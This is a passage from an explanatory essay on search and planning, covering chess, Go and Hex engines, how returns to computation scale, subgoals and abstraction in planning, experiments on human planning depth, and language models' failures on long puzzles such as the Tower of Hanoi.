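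DeepMind reported that AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, with 155 wins, 6 losses and the rest drawn. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero's better judgement of each position made up for searching a thousand times more slowly. Stockfish had no neural network at the time. It has since added a small one and retaken the lead, with Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaZero's method, close behind. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their ratings on one engine list in April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela.

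### What more computing buys

Those are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated D points higher should score a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available game points, with a draw counting as half a point. A 200-point rating lead means an expected score of about 76 percent, and a 400-point lead means about 91 percent, or odds of ten to one.

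Ken Thompson made the earliest careful measurements of the value of deeper search in the early 1980s, when he played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other at different depths. Its rating rose from roughly 1,240 at four plies to 2,330 at nine. The fifth ply added more than 300 points and the ninth about 120.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) provide newer figures in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs, which included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. Without search, a program can either play the move to which its network gives the highest probability, which takes one evaluation, or compare the network's values for the positions after each legal move, which takes about 30.

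| Program | Highest probability | Best value one move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Going from one evaluation to 400 is 8.6 doublings, so each doubling added an average of about 80 points for AlphaZero and 65 for Leela. This range is short and starts from almost no search, where gains are probably largest. The benefit looks even larger in Go, where DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with its full search and 3,055 when it played from the network alone.

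How a program divides its time also affects how well it plays. Ruoss and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish that used about the same total time. One spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move. The other had 1.5 seconds for the whole position, which it could divide freely, and it was rated 224 points higher. Part of that gap may have arisen because the first version chose arbitrarily among moves it scored as certain wins.

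A million-fold increase in computing is about 20 doublings. It adds four plies at an effective branching factor of 35, nearly eight with perfectly ordered alpha-beta pruning, and about 20 at a factor of 2. A selective engine searches most lines to only a fraction of its stated depth, so those 20 plies help less than 20 plies of full search would. If every doubling kept adding 65 to 80 rating points, a million-fold increase would add 1,300 to 1,600. The gain in chess would almost certainly be smaller, because two players close to perfection mostly draw.

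### Trading training for search

An engine's developers can use computing power before the game, for training, or during it, for search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how well one substitutes for the other in the board game Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played the snapshots against each other in about 700 million games. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could measure how far each network fell short of perfect play.

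Ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points on every board size, for players between random and perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the games. Jones notes a similar result in a much simpler game, where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. He leaves open whether the similarity is a coincidence.

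On the 9 × 9 board, Jones then varied the search from 1 node to 512. For every tenfold increase in training, the program needed about 15 times less search to play equally well, until the search was down to a single node. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. His suggested explanation for the result is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet.

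The computation needed to learn to play almost perfectly rose about sevenfold with each step in board size. That growth is exponential, but much slower than the growth in the number of positions. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty, black or white, which multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 3^17, or about 129 million. The network must have learned patterns that apply to enormous numbers of positions at once. Training on the 9 × 9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. At the same rate of growth, a 13 × 13 board would take about 300 days, though MoHex could no longer confirm that the result was perfect.

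Later work partly supports this. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a smooth curve to Jones's search results for one network and accurately predicted the network's strength with larger searches. But how much a search helps also depends on what guides it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compared searches guided by neural networks with ones guided by explicit rules on a 13 × 13 Hex board, and found that the benefit of searching more varied widely among them. None of these searches won a game against KataHex, an engine built for Hex.

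### Chess without search

Jones's trade-off raises the question of whether training could replace search altogether, which Ruoss and colleagues tested in chess. They took ten million games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network scores each legal move once and plays the highest-scoring one, without searching the opponent's replies.

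In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level there. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, where it had to find every move of the solution. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

The network's Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network did so much better against people. People resign lost positions that another program would play on, programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. When several moves all looked like certain wins, the network could keep switching between winning plans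 instead of finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish pick the move in those positions.

This is strong evidence that an engine can play very well without searching during the game. The engine still depended on search, because a search program had already produced the estimates, which took the equivalent of 24 years on one processor. Ruoss and colleagues call this amortized planning, because the search happens first and every later game benefits from it. The network might also do some searching itself. Its layers run one after another, so they could in principle work through a few moves step by step, and deeper networks did play better, up to about 16 layers.

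The Leela team has since built stronger networks of this kind. Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, show one recognizing a fortress, a position in which the side with less material can hold out forever. Search is bad at finding fortresses because a draw by lack of progress lies far deeper than it can look. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined BT4, a later Leela network, and reports that it beat a human player rated above 2100 by 5–0 while running only once per move. Five games against a player of that level are weak evidence that BT4 plays at grandmaster level.

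### Checking engines against perfect play

Ratings compare engines with each other, so they can't show how far the best engine is from perfect play. Endgame tables can show this for positions with few pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested two Leela networks on 20.7 million positions from nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. One network came from early in training, shortly after Leela had started from random play, and the other was close to the best of its generation. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Adding up their results gives the following numbers of mistakes.

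| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 | 171,949 |
| Strong | 47,586 | 714 |

Search removed more than 90 percent of the weak network's mistakes, but the weak network with search still made more than three times as many mistakes as the strong network without it. The strong network with search made a mistake in about one position in 29,000. Larger searches generally reduced mistakes further, though not in every type of endgame.

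A short search can also lead to a worse move than the network's probabilities favour. In one position, the strong network gave the winning pawn advance a probability of 0.356 and a king move that only draws 0.348. But its value output was higher for the king move, so the search kept exploring that move and chose it with up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200, the search reached positions that the network evaluated as winning, and from 2,700 on it chose the pawn advance. In another position, it needed about 12,000 simulations.

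These tests covered every type of position equally, including many that rarely arise in games, and the network made more mistakes where there were fewer positions to learn from. Sadmine and colleagues extended the comparison to Stockfish and to a sample of positions with five pieces. Leela's raw network made mistakes in 1.3 percent of winning positions, compared with 1.5 percent for Stockfish's, and a search of up to 400 nodes again removed most of the mistakes in the endgames they tried. They set both engines to a rating of 2850, well below full strength, so the results provide little evidence about which engine plays endgames better in a tournament.

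With 32 pieces on the board, no table exists, and an engine may have serious weaknesses that its usual opponents never expose. In Go, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest engines, and reported in 2023 that it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. The program lets KataGo surround a group of stones, then captures the surrounding ring, which KataGo's network rates as safe until it is too late to save. The program was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method from the program's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top engine. Letting KataGo search far more made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

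### Whether returns diminish depends on the scale

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the common summary of results like these, that exponentially more computing brings only linear gains, depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings measure a player's strength on a logarithmic scale, where a player ten times as strong as another has ten-to-one odds against them. Adding 400 Elo points multiplies strength by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength. Ord says that either could be used as the main measure of progress.

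In Jones's Hex games, the returns to training diminished in Elo but increased slightly in strength. Ten times the training added 500 Elo points, which multiplies strength by 10^(500/400), or about 18. In the chess tournament, the returns to search diminished on both scales, since 400 times as many evaluations multiplied Leela's strength by only about 26 and AlphaZero's by about 54.

Haque's endgame results show the same problem with a different pair of scales. Adding 400 simulations made the strong network's mistakes 67 times rarer, from an average of one in 435 positions to one in 29,000. The same gain looks negligible when measured as the share of correct moves, which rose from 99.77 to 99.997 percent. Ord gives a similar example in which a system's average time between failures goes to infinity while its reliability rises only to 100 percent.

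It isn't clear that any of these scales is the right one, and Ord doubts that there is a fact of the matter. The choice depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone who needs a long series of moves without a single error will care about the time between mistakes, while someone who has already won gains nothing from further improvement. The choice of scale doesn't change which of two engines usually wins, how much computing the weaker one needs to draw level, or how many extra plies a million-fold increase in computing adds.

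### Odds games

Material handicaps can also measure an advantage in skill. The stronger player starts without a piece, and the handicap that makes the match even shows the size of the advantage. An engine that starts a knight down would presumably lose to a perfect opponent, however deeply it searched, so its chances against a human depend on creating positions that the human will misplay.

Ordinary engines turned out to be bad at this. Joshi tested Leela without its queen against a fixed opponent:

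| Positions searched per move | Wins with standard search | Wins with modified search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard method, more search helped at first and then hurt. The search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies, so the further it looks, the more clearly every move loses. It then gives little preference to a tricky move over one that loses quietly. Joshi's modification stops improving the opponent's side of the search after a small number of visits. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies in proportion to those early visits, mistakes included, while it continues to improve the engine's own moves. With this more realistic model of the opponent, the engine gained from every increase in search. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that the best moves matter much less in odds games than creating and keeping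 up tension.

Retraining the network made a large difference too. The grandmaster David Navara beat an ordinary version of Leela 7–3 at knight odds in March 2024, according to the Vietnamese news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* (VnExpress). Later that year, with a network trained for odds games, Leela beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost 14–2 at knight odds. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura also lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook.

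Those were all fast games, and people do much better with time to think. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, beat Leela 4.5–3.5 at knight odds with an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Naphth, 2025) gives Leela's settings as 20,000 positions per move with the special network. VnExpress reports that Benjamin won the first two games by keeping the position closed, with the pawns locked, which leaves an engine fewer chances to create complications.

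Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a larger test at a slow time limit. Leela started each game without one of its rooks and, in 31 games, won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The players had an average rating of 2166, and many were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings. Those who beat Leela all scored at least 97 percent on Lichess's accuracy measure. The project estimates that, at this speed, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. In three-minute games with two extra seconds per move, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 at rook odds against players in the world's top 50, compared with 2321 in Jerusalem. Most of that difference of about 600 points comes from people playing worse when they have to hurry.

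In a blitz challenge that had ended by March 2026, Leela gave up even more, starting without its queen while the opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, who is rated above 2700 at blitz, won with an overall score of 20–14. Apart from VnExpress, the sources for these match results are people involved in the project, though anyone can replay the Jerusalem games on Lichess.

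Odds games therefore show that superior play can make up for a large material deficit if the opponent makes mistakes. The deficit an engine can overcome is smaller when the opponent is stronger or has more time, and it also depends on how well the engine's search predicts the opponent's errors.

### What closed games leave out

Chess and Go are unusually well suited to search. The rules determine every legal move, its exact effect and who has won, and both players can see the whole board. An engine can therefore look 30 plies ahead without any error about which positions the moves lead to. The only uncertainty is how good those positions are.

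A planner outside a game usually has to predict the effects of its actions. If each prediction is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a 50-step plan has about a 61 percent chance of going entirely as predicted, and a 100-step plan about 37 percent. Looking further ahead therefore helps less than it does in chess, because the later steps rest on doubtful predictions. The planner also has to think of its options, because it isn't given a list of them.

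A program can sometimes learn the rules for itself. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, searched with a model of the game that it had learned from experience, and it matched AlphaZero in chess and slightly surpassed it in Go. But it learned from millions of games that a computer could play quickly, with fixed rules and clear results. At one game a day, AlphaZero's 44 million training games would take about 120,000 years.

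Many problems also lack a reliable score. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. A company choosing a strategy may wait years for the result, and it can't then replay the decision with a different choice. Joshi's queen-odds experiment shows how a wrong assumption can spoil a search even in chess, where the rules are certain. The standard search's only wrong assumption was about its opponent, yet it won fewer games when it searched 20,000 positions per move than when it searched 800.

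## Splitting plans into parts, and how people plan

A planner can often handle a plan that is too long to search in one piece by splitting it into parts. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible plans. Suppose the planner knows four subgoals, situations the plan has to reach, spaced five steps apart, with the goal itself as the fourth. Each five-step stretch then needs at most 100,000 trials, and the whole plan at most 400,000. At one trial per second, that takes less than five days, while trying every undivided plan would take about three trillion years.

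Splitting a plan into n equal stretches cuts the work from b^d to n × b^(d/n). If the planner can always find subgoals five steps apart, doubling the plan's length only doubles the work.

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Only one of the 10^20 combinations opens it, and a thief trying them blindly would need about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set one dial at a time. That takes about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all.

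The clicks help this much only because each dial works independently. If the dials were linked in pairs, and a pair clicked only when both of its dials were right, the thief would need about 5,000 attempts for each of the five pairs, or 25,000 in total. If they were linked in two groups of five, the total would be about 10 billion. False clicks do less harm. If one wrong setting on every dial also clicks, the thief has two candidates per dial and at most 2^10, or 1,024, combinations left to try.

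The planner also needs to know the subgoals, or at least have a short list of candidates. If any of 50 situations might be a useful subgoal in the 20-step plan, the planner can search five steps ahead from the start and from each of the 50 situations, then look for a chain that leads to the goal. That takes 51 × 10^5, or 5.1 million, trials. Without such a list, finding the subgoals may be as hard as finding the plan.

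Finally, the planner has to be able to keep the parts it has finished. In Simon's parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and each has a one percent chance of being interrupted while adding a part. When Tempus is interrupted, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on. Tempus goes out of business because, by Simon's estimate, he takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. The full calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts at a unit, although about nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts.

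The parts of real systems are rarely as independent as the dials. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts affect each other only weakly. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only through totals or averages. Take the ten-day holiday with ten activities to choose from each day. If the days don't affect each other, the traveller can pick the best activity for each day by looking at 100 options instead of 10^10 plans. If the days share a budget of 100 coins, the traveller can plan the remaining days knowing only how many coins are left. Dynamic programming then takes about 10,000 steps (10 days × 101 possible amounts left × 10 activities).

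### When one goal undoes another

Some goals interfere with each other so strongly that a planner can't achieve them one at a time. The Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, is a small example from the blocks world. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

- If the agent puts A on B first, it has to move C out of the way and then stack A on B. To get B onto C, it must then take A off again.
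- If it puts B on C first, both blocks sit on top of A. To get A onto B, it must take the pile apart.

The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. A planner finds it only by considering both goals together.

Interference is worse in the 2 × 2 × 2 version of Rubik's Cube. The natural subgoals are to put the corners in place one by one, but Korf (1985) observes that every known method for solving this cube has to disturb corners that are already right. The number of correct corners is a poor measure of progress because it has to fall at times during these solutions.

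Korf's remedy was to store macro-operators, or macros, each a fixed sequence of moves that the program treats as a single action. Each macro puts one more corner in place. It may disturb the finished corners, but it restores them by the end.

This takes only 75 macros, even though holding one corner still leaves 3,674,160 possible arrangements of the other seven. The first of those seven can be in any of seven places with any of three twists. One of these 21 cases is already right, so the program needs 20 macros. The next corner has 18 cases and needs 17 macros, and the following ones need 14, 11, 8 and 5. The last corner is then right automatically. The total stays small because the macros for each corner are added, while the number of arrangements is the product of the cases, 21 × 18 × 15 × 12 × 9 × 6.

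The program has to search for the macros beforehand, and the solutions it builds from them are usually longer than necessary. It also needs a way to choose which macro to use. A blind search that added all 75 macros to the cube's nine basic moves would have 84 options at every step. The table avoids this by listing exactly one macro for each case.

In a 1987 paper, Korf analysed subgoals, macros and abstraction together. He called subgoals serializable if a planner can achieve them in some order without undoing an earlier one. No one has found such an order for the corners of Rubik's Cube. He also proposed measuring a problem's difficulty by its subgoal distance, the number of steps needed to get from one achieved subgoal to the next. The planner has no sign of progress between subgoals, so the work grows exponentially with that distance, whatever the length of the whole plan.

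### Planning the outline first

Abstraction means leaving out details, solving the simpler problem, and then using its solution as an outline. A driver crossing a country chooses the motorways before the streets at either end. Korf calculated that, under favourable assumptions, using enough levels of abstraction can make the work proportional to the logarithm of the number of states, rather than to the number itself. Since the number of states can be around b^d, the work then grows in proportion to d, the length of the plan.

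*A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* likewise proves that planning in levels can reduce an exponential search space to a linear one, but it concedes that the assumptions would be hard to guarantee in general. It applies the method to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks and pegs A, B and C, the levels work as follows:

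- Ignoring all but the largest disk, the plan is one move, from A to C.
- The middle disk has to be out of the way, so the planner adds a move from A to B before this and one from B to C after it.
- The smallest disk needs one move before, between and after these three, which makes seven.

At each level the moves already in the plan stay in the same order, and the planner only has to fit single moves around them. With ten disks the plan still has 1,023 moves, but finding it requires almost no search.

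Few problems divide so neatly. Knoblock (1994) describes ALPINE, a program that finds levels of abstraction automatically and guarantees that filling in the details won't change the structure of the outline. In his experiments, these levels greatly reduced the search a planning program had to do. But the guarantee doesn't mean the details can always be filled in. If the motorway bridge is closed, the driver has to go back and find another outline. Many later planning programs therefore use the simplified problem only as a heuristic for searching the original one.

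### What chess masters see

In the late 1930s, Adriaan de Groot, whose counts of legal moves Shannon used, began studying how chess players choose a move. He gave unfamiliar positions to players, including some of the world's best, and asked them to think aloud. The grandmasters chose better moves than the strong amateurs, but they did not look much further ahead or consider many more moves. Players in both groups typically mentioned a few dozen positions, whereas a full search to four plies reaches about 1.5 million.

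People can't report everything they consider, especially moves they reject at a glance, so these counts are probably too low. Still, nobody could have considered a million positions without reporting them. Most of the grandmasters' advantage in de Groot's positions had to come from which moves they considered and how well they judged them.

In a 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested how well one chess master, one good club player and one beginner remembered positions. Each looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others, so his advantage did not come from a better memory for arrangements in general. Chase and Simon concluded that masters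 see familiar groups of pieces as single units, which they called chunks.

Three people are a very small sample, but later studies found the same large advantage for real positions. They also found a small one for random positions, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance. To explain how masters choose moves as well as how they rebuild positions, the theory must also assume that familiar patterns bring promising moves to mind, so a master has fewer options to consider.

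Other psychologists thought that this account undervalued looking ahead. Dennis Holding argued that strong players also search better, and in 2004 Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet reported that skilled players search more widely and more deeply than weaker ones. De Groot's result may have depended on the positions he used, because grandmasters search deeply only when they can't quickly see a good move.

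### Stopping at a large loss

Chess is too complicated for researchers to know every option a player considered, so some study much smaller problems. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. From each box they could move to either of two others, and every move brought a gain or a loss. They had to plan sequences of two to eight moves, so the largest tree had 2^8, or 256, sequences. Some moves brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group, while the largest gain was 140 in every group.

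The volunteers tended to stop considering a sequence once it reached a large loss, even when a larger gain followed. For example, a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 is worth +40 in total. If someone stops thinking at the loss half the time and counts whatever follows as zero, the sequence seems to be worth −100 + 70 = −30 on average, and they avoid it.

A simple dislike of losses could have a similar effect, so Huys and colleagues fitted models that included it. They found that people did give losses about 1.4 times the weight of equal gains, but the models still fitted better when they also allowed for people stopping their search at large losses. The best model matched 91 percent of choices, compared with 77 percent for one that searched every sequence to the end.

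Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this shortcut can change the answer. In the group with losses of 140, skipping the rest of a branch did no harm, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. It did the most harm in the group with losses of 70. Yet the estimated tendency to stop was similar in all three groups, which suggests that people stopped more by reflex than by calculation. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

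The volunteers could overcome the reflex in small trees, where many accepted an early loss of 70 to reach the gain that followed. They often missed the same opportunity when it came later in a longer sequence.

### Practice and planning depth

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, chose a game between these extremes. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. It has about 1.2 × 10^16 positions in which the game is still going on, but the rules take a minute to learn, so researchers can watch complete beginners improve.

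The researchers fitted a model to each player's moves. It scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, searches the most promising line first and drops moves that look poor. It makes errors because its scores include random noise and it sometimes leaves a pattern out of the count. In games between 40 people, it predicted 41 percent of the moves not used to fit it, far more than chance. To estimate how far ahead a player was looking, the researchers measured the length of the best line in the model's search tree.

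In one experiment, 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their ratings rose by about 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63 percent against their earlier selves, and their estimated planning depth rose by about one ply. The researchers attributed 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players did not get better at weighing the patterns.

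A second dataset came from 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Their planning depth also rose by about one ply over 100 games, and they overlooked less. Unlike the people in the laboratory, they also got better at weighing patterns, perhaps because they started out worse at it. The similar increase in depth in both groups is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on who volunteers for an experiment.

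When another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their estimated search depth rose with the time limit, but their playing strength didn't. In the model, this is because they overlooked more in the slower games, which cancelled the benefit of looking further. The depth estimate may also partly measure something other than useful search.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place this work in the older debate over whether expertise comes mainly from pattern recognition or search, and note that the game is relatively simple. Chess has many more patterns that players learn only through long experience, so recognizing them may matter more there. Pattern recognition may also help search. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that better players were better at remembering the patterns their model uses to judge positions. They suggest that recognizing patterns faster lets a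 player judge more positions in the same time, and so search further ahead.

### How people choose subgoals

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) asked where people would split a route. Their theory scores every possible subgoal by adding the number of steps in the resulting routes to the time a search program needs to find them, averaged over all the trips someone might have to make. The best subgoal is the one with the lowest score.

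Each participant explored one of 30 networks of eight places. The screen showed the places in random order around a circle, so distances on it meant nothing. After 30 trips, participants answered questions about which places they would use as subgoals. Across the 806 people analyzed, the theory predicted these answers better than two rival theories that explain subgoals without considering the effort of search.

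A simpler rule, called betweenness centrality, did better still. It picks the place that the largest number of shortest routes pass through. Suppose a river has three villages on each bank, and roads connect the villages on the same bank to each other and to a bridge. Nine of the 15 possible trips between villages cross the bridge, so the rule picks it as the subgoal. People may use a rule like this as an easier substitute for working out how much searching is needed, although calculating betweenness exactly would require already knowing the shortest routes.

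The answers were related to the routes people had taken. When several shortest routes were available, participants had taken one through their chosen subgoal about 75 percent of the time, slightly more than the 70 percent expected if they had picked among those routes at random. The instructions had suggested setting subgoals, so the experiment is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of how often they use them.

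Whether a subgoal helps also depends on how the planner searches. Correa and colleagues found that using a halfway point as a subgoal reduced the work for programs that search systematically but increased it for one that wanders at random, because that program often reaches the goal without passing through the subgoal.

A good subgoal can even lie off the shortest route. *A space of goals* gives the example of "aiming off", which mountaineers use in poor visibility. A walker looking for a footbridge in fog deliberately heads for a point on the stream well to the left of it, and so knows to turn right on reaching the water. The route is longer but needs much less accurate navigation. The same paper describes an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues in which people found their way around obstacles on a grid. The results indicated that people plan with a simplified mental picture of the task.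 ALPINE performs the same kind of abstraction, but with a guarantee that people don't have.

### Deciding how long to think

Planners also have to divide limited thinking between decisions. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, people chose a path across a display one step at a time. With two options per step, looking d steps ahead means comparing 2^d paths and adding up d values for each, which takes 64 additions for four steps and 160 for five. Someone who can manage 64 additions per step can therefore look four steps ahead and replan after every step, or look five ahead and replan every two and a half steps. Participants who looked further ahead did replan less often, as they would if the amount of computation they could do per step were roughly fixed.

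Online chess provides a test outside the laboratory. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compared two positions that came up repeatedly in games on Lichess, with more than 12,000 moves for each. In one position, Stockfish's best move after a one-ply search was still its best after 15 plies, so thinking longer had no benefit. In the other, the deeper search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

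Players with more time on their clocks thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much larger in the one where thinking could help. Extra time led to better moves only in that position, and the gain soon levelled off. Extra time helped weaker players most, since stronger players already chose good moves in one-minute games. Holding, by contrast, had reported that time pressure affected experts more. The new result may be specific to this position, which could have been easy enough for a strong player to solve at a glance.

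Two positions can't establish a general rule, and players choose their own time limits, so those who prefer slow games may differ in other ways. But an earlier study by Evan Russek and colleagues covered a much wider range of positions and also found that players, particularly strong ones, think longer in positions where extra thought helps more. So people act, at least roughly, as though they were economizing on search.

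### What a fitted model can't settle

A model can predict people's choices without reasoning the way they do. Ruoss's chess network often picks the same move as Stockfish, although it does not explicitly search through the opponent's replies. Someone who saw only the network's moves could still fit a search model to them and estimate a "planning depth". Similarly, a beginner whose estimated depth rises from five plies to six may be looking further ahead, or may have learned to recognize positions that used to require looking ahead.

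Van Opheusden and colleagues tried to reduce this uncertainty. They compared their main model with 22 alternatives, and the link between skill and depth held up across versions. They also tested the model on data they had not used to fit it. Its predictions of how long people would think had an average correlation of 0.35 with the actual times. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares the model searched had a correlation of 0.54 with the squares people looked at. A player who only recognized patterns would have less reason to look at squares where pieces might go several moves later.

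The absolute depth is much less certain than the change in depth. The model fits best when it searches four to six plies ahead, which is further than the players said they looked or earlier studies had found. This is partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. When the researchers let it stop earlier, the estimated depth fell, but they couldn't tell from the players' choices which stopping rule was right.

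The subgoal experiment has a similar problem. Across all 11,117 possible networks of eight places, the version of Correa's theory that fitted people best made predictions very close to those of betweenness centrality, a measure of how many routes pass through a place. So a person who estimates the cost of searching would give nearly the same answers as one who remembers which places many routes pass through. The researchers did add short trips to other places, which ruled out the simplest memory explanation, that people just name the place they visited most.

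Experiments like these therefore can't alone settle whether intelligence is computation, though they can narrow down which computations would fit the behaviour. Measurements taken while people think would help more. Van Opheusden and colleagues predict that if players search the way their model does, brain activity during a move should follow the model's changing estimate of how good the position is.

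## Language models tested on long plans

A planner can fail at a long task by not finding a plan or by making a mistake while carrying it out. Finding a plan gets harder as the options multiply. Longer plans are also harder to carry out, even with only one option at every step, because each step adds another chance of a mistake. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and mistakes aren't corrected, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. At 99 percent per step, this falls to 50 percent after about 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent after about 693.

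Cutting a planner's error rate per step to a tenth lets it carry out plans about ten times as long, but making its search ten times as fast lets it look only one step further ahead if each step has ten options. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) also separates the buildup of errors from the growth of the search in language models, and argues that more search alone won't keep long reasoning reliable.

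Language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many newer ones are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Researchers often test them on the Tower of Hanoi, which needs 2^n − 1 moves for n disks but almost no search. The position of the last 1 in the move number, written in binary, determines which disk moves. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk also always moves around the pegs in the same direction. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplies this rule in one of its test questions.

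Sokoban does need search. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse and can't pull them. A box in a corner is stuck, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player notices. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, and no simple rule solves every map.

### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four kinds of puzzle to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero.

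| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Where the collapse began |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi with n disks | 2^n − 1 | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping: n red and n blue checkers swap sides | (n + 1)^2 − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing: n actors and their n agents share a small boat | Grows roughly in line with n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |

In the fourth puzzle, the blocks world, the models failed completely when there were about 30 blocks or more. Near the point of complete failure, they also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left.

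Combinatorial explosion can't explain the failures at River Crossing and Checker Jumping. With three pairs, River Crossing has at most 2^7 = 128 states, because each of the six people and the boat must be on one bank or the other. Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour has at most 630 states. A simple program could check every state in an instant.

Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models a solution procedure, and their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models had trouble with execution, since the procedure leaves no choices to make. But the procedure for Checker Jumping is itself a search that tries the possible moves in turn and backs up from dead ends, so a model that failed with it may have failed at either searching or execution.

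Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments were at fault, and made three main objections. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

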